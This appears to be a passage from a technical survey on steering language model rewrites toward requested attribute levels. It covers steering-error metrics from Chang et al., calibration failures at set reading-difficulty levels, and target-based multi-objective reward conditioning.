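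Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) directly measured how far models missed the requested levels in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They had models rewrite texts and used fixed formulas to score reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each from 0 to 1. The main test had 64 source texts with 32 requests each. Every request called for changes to three of the four qualities, with "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. Chang and colleagues grouped the scores into the same broad steps so that models would not lose points for the vagueness of these words.

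The steering error is the distance between the requested scores and the actual ones. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality measures side effects, as the share of the total movement at right angles to the request. Suppose a text scores 0.2 for difficulty and 0.5 for formality, and a user wants difficulty raised to 0.6 and formality unchanged. If the rewrite scores 0.5 for difficulty and 0.8 for formality, it is 0.1 short of the requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. It also moved 0.3 in formality, out of a total movement of 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.71.

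The median steering error was 0.429 for GPT-4.1 and 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.770 for levels chosen at random. Larger models came closer to the requested size of change, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved. The best median orthogonality was 0.718, from Llama-3.3-70B, so a typical rewrite moved about as far in directions the user had not requested as in the requested one.

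Some side effects follow the usual patterns of written English. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal too. Its median error was 0.404 when it was asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions. A user who wants an unusual combination is therefore less likely to get it.

More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but left severe side effects. Sampling several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With four samples, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's error with one sample. Further gains required many more samples, because each doubling lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

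Chang and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to reduce the steering error, in a simpler test with only difficulty and formality. The mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, below the 0.210 that the untrained model reached with the best of 128 samples. Mean orthogonality rose from 0.147 to 0.160, but the 0.147 is misleadingly low because the untrained model copied the source text on 13% of prompts, which avoids side effects by ignoring the request. Training on miscalibration alone raised orthogonality to 0.366, so the reward has to cover the qualities a user doesn't mention.

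After training, side effects were almost equal for requests that moved difficulty and formality together and requests that moved them apart. Chang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to control the two separately. But the gap closed mainly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests that moved them together. For requests that moved them apart, side effects fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

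Naming a specific level does not ensure that a model will reach it. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) asked three models for passages at one of five difficulty levels. With a single prompt, gpt-5-mini and gemini-3-flash hit the requested level 31.6% of the time and grok-4.1-fast 21.1%. These models received instructions in words and had not learned from scored responses, so a model like SteerLM might do better.

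At the two easiest levels, passages came out about 2 to 3 school grades too easy. At level 3 they were about 6 grades too hard, and at the top two levels 9 to 12 grades too hard. Asking for a different level would not produce level 3 text, because requests for levels 1 and 2 give text that is too easy and requests for the others give text that is too hard. The paper proposes a program that measures each draft and requests an edit to make it easier or harder as needed.

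### What a target requires from the user

A target on the front keeps its meaning when developers rescale a reward, if they also convert the labels. The z-scores in Rewards-in-Context are less stable, because new training data can change which reward level a score of 1.0 corresponds to.

Targets also break the ties on the straight front from A to C, because a user can ask for the mixture that averages (0.3, 0.7). Users can also ask for less of a good quality, which non-negative weights never reward. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit this by requesting harmful scores, and suggest adding checks and filters. A developer could also set a minimum harmlessness score that no target can override.

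The main disadvantage is that users have to know roughly what is possible. High helpfulness at the lowest verbosity may be realistic for a question about a date but not for one about tax law. A fixed target may be too easy for one prompt and impossible for the next, whereas with fixed weights the optimizer finds the best trade-off available for each prompt at the given exchange rate. Wierzbicki proposes showing users the range of each objective before they choose. Optimizing each objective separately gives the best values, but the worst values on the front are hard to compute when there are more than two objectives.

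Score-conditioned models also need training examples of the score combination a user requests. Rewards-in-Context used a dataset of about 160,000 prompts and responses. If two standardized rewards were independent and normally distributed, about 710 of those responses would score above 1.5 on both. If the rewards had a correlation of −0.5, fewer than 30 would. Generating more responses helps only if the model already produces the rare combination sometimes.
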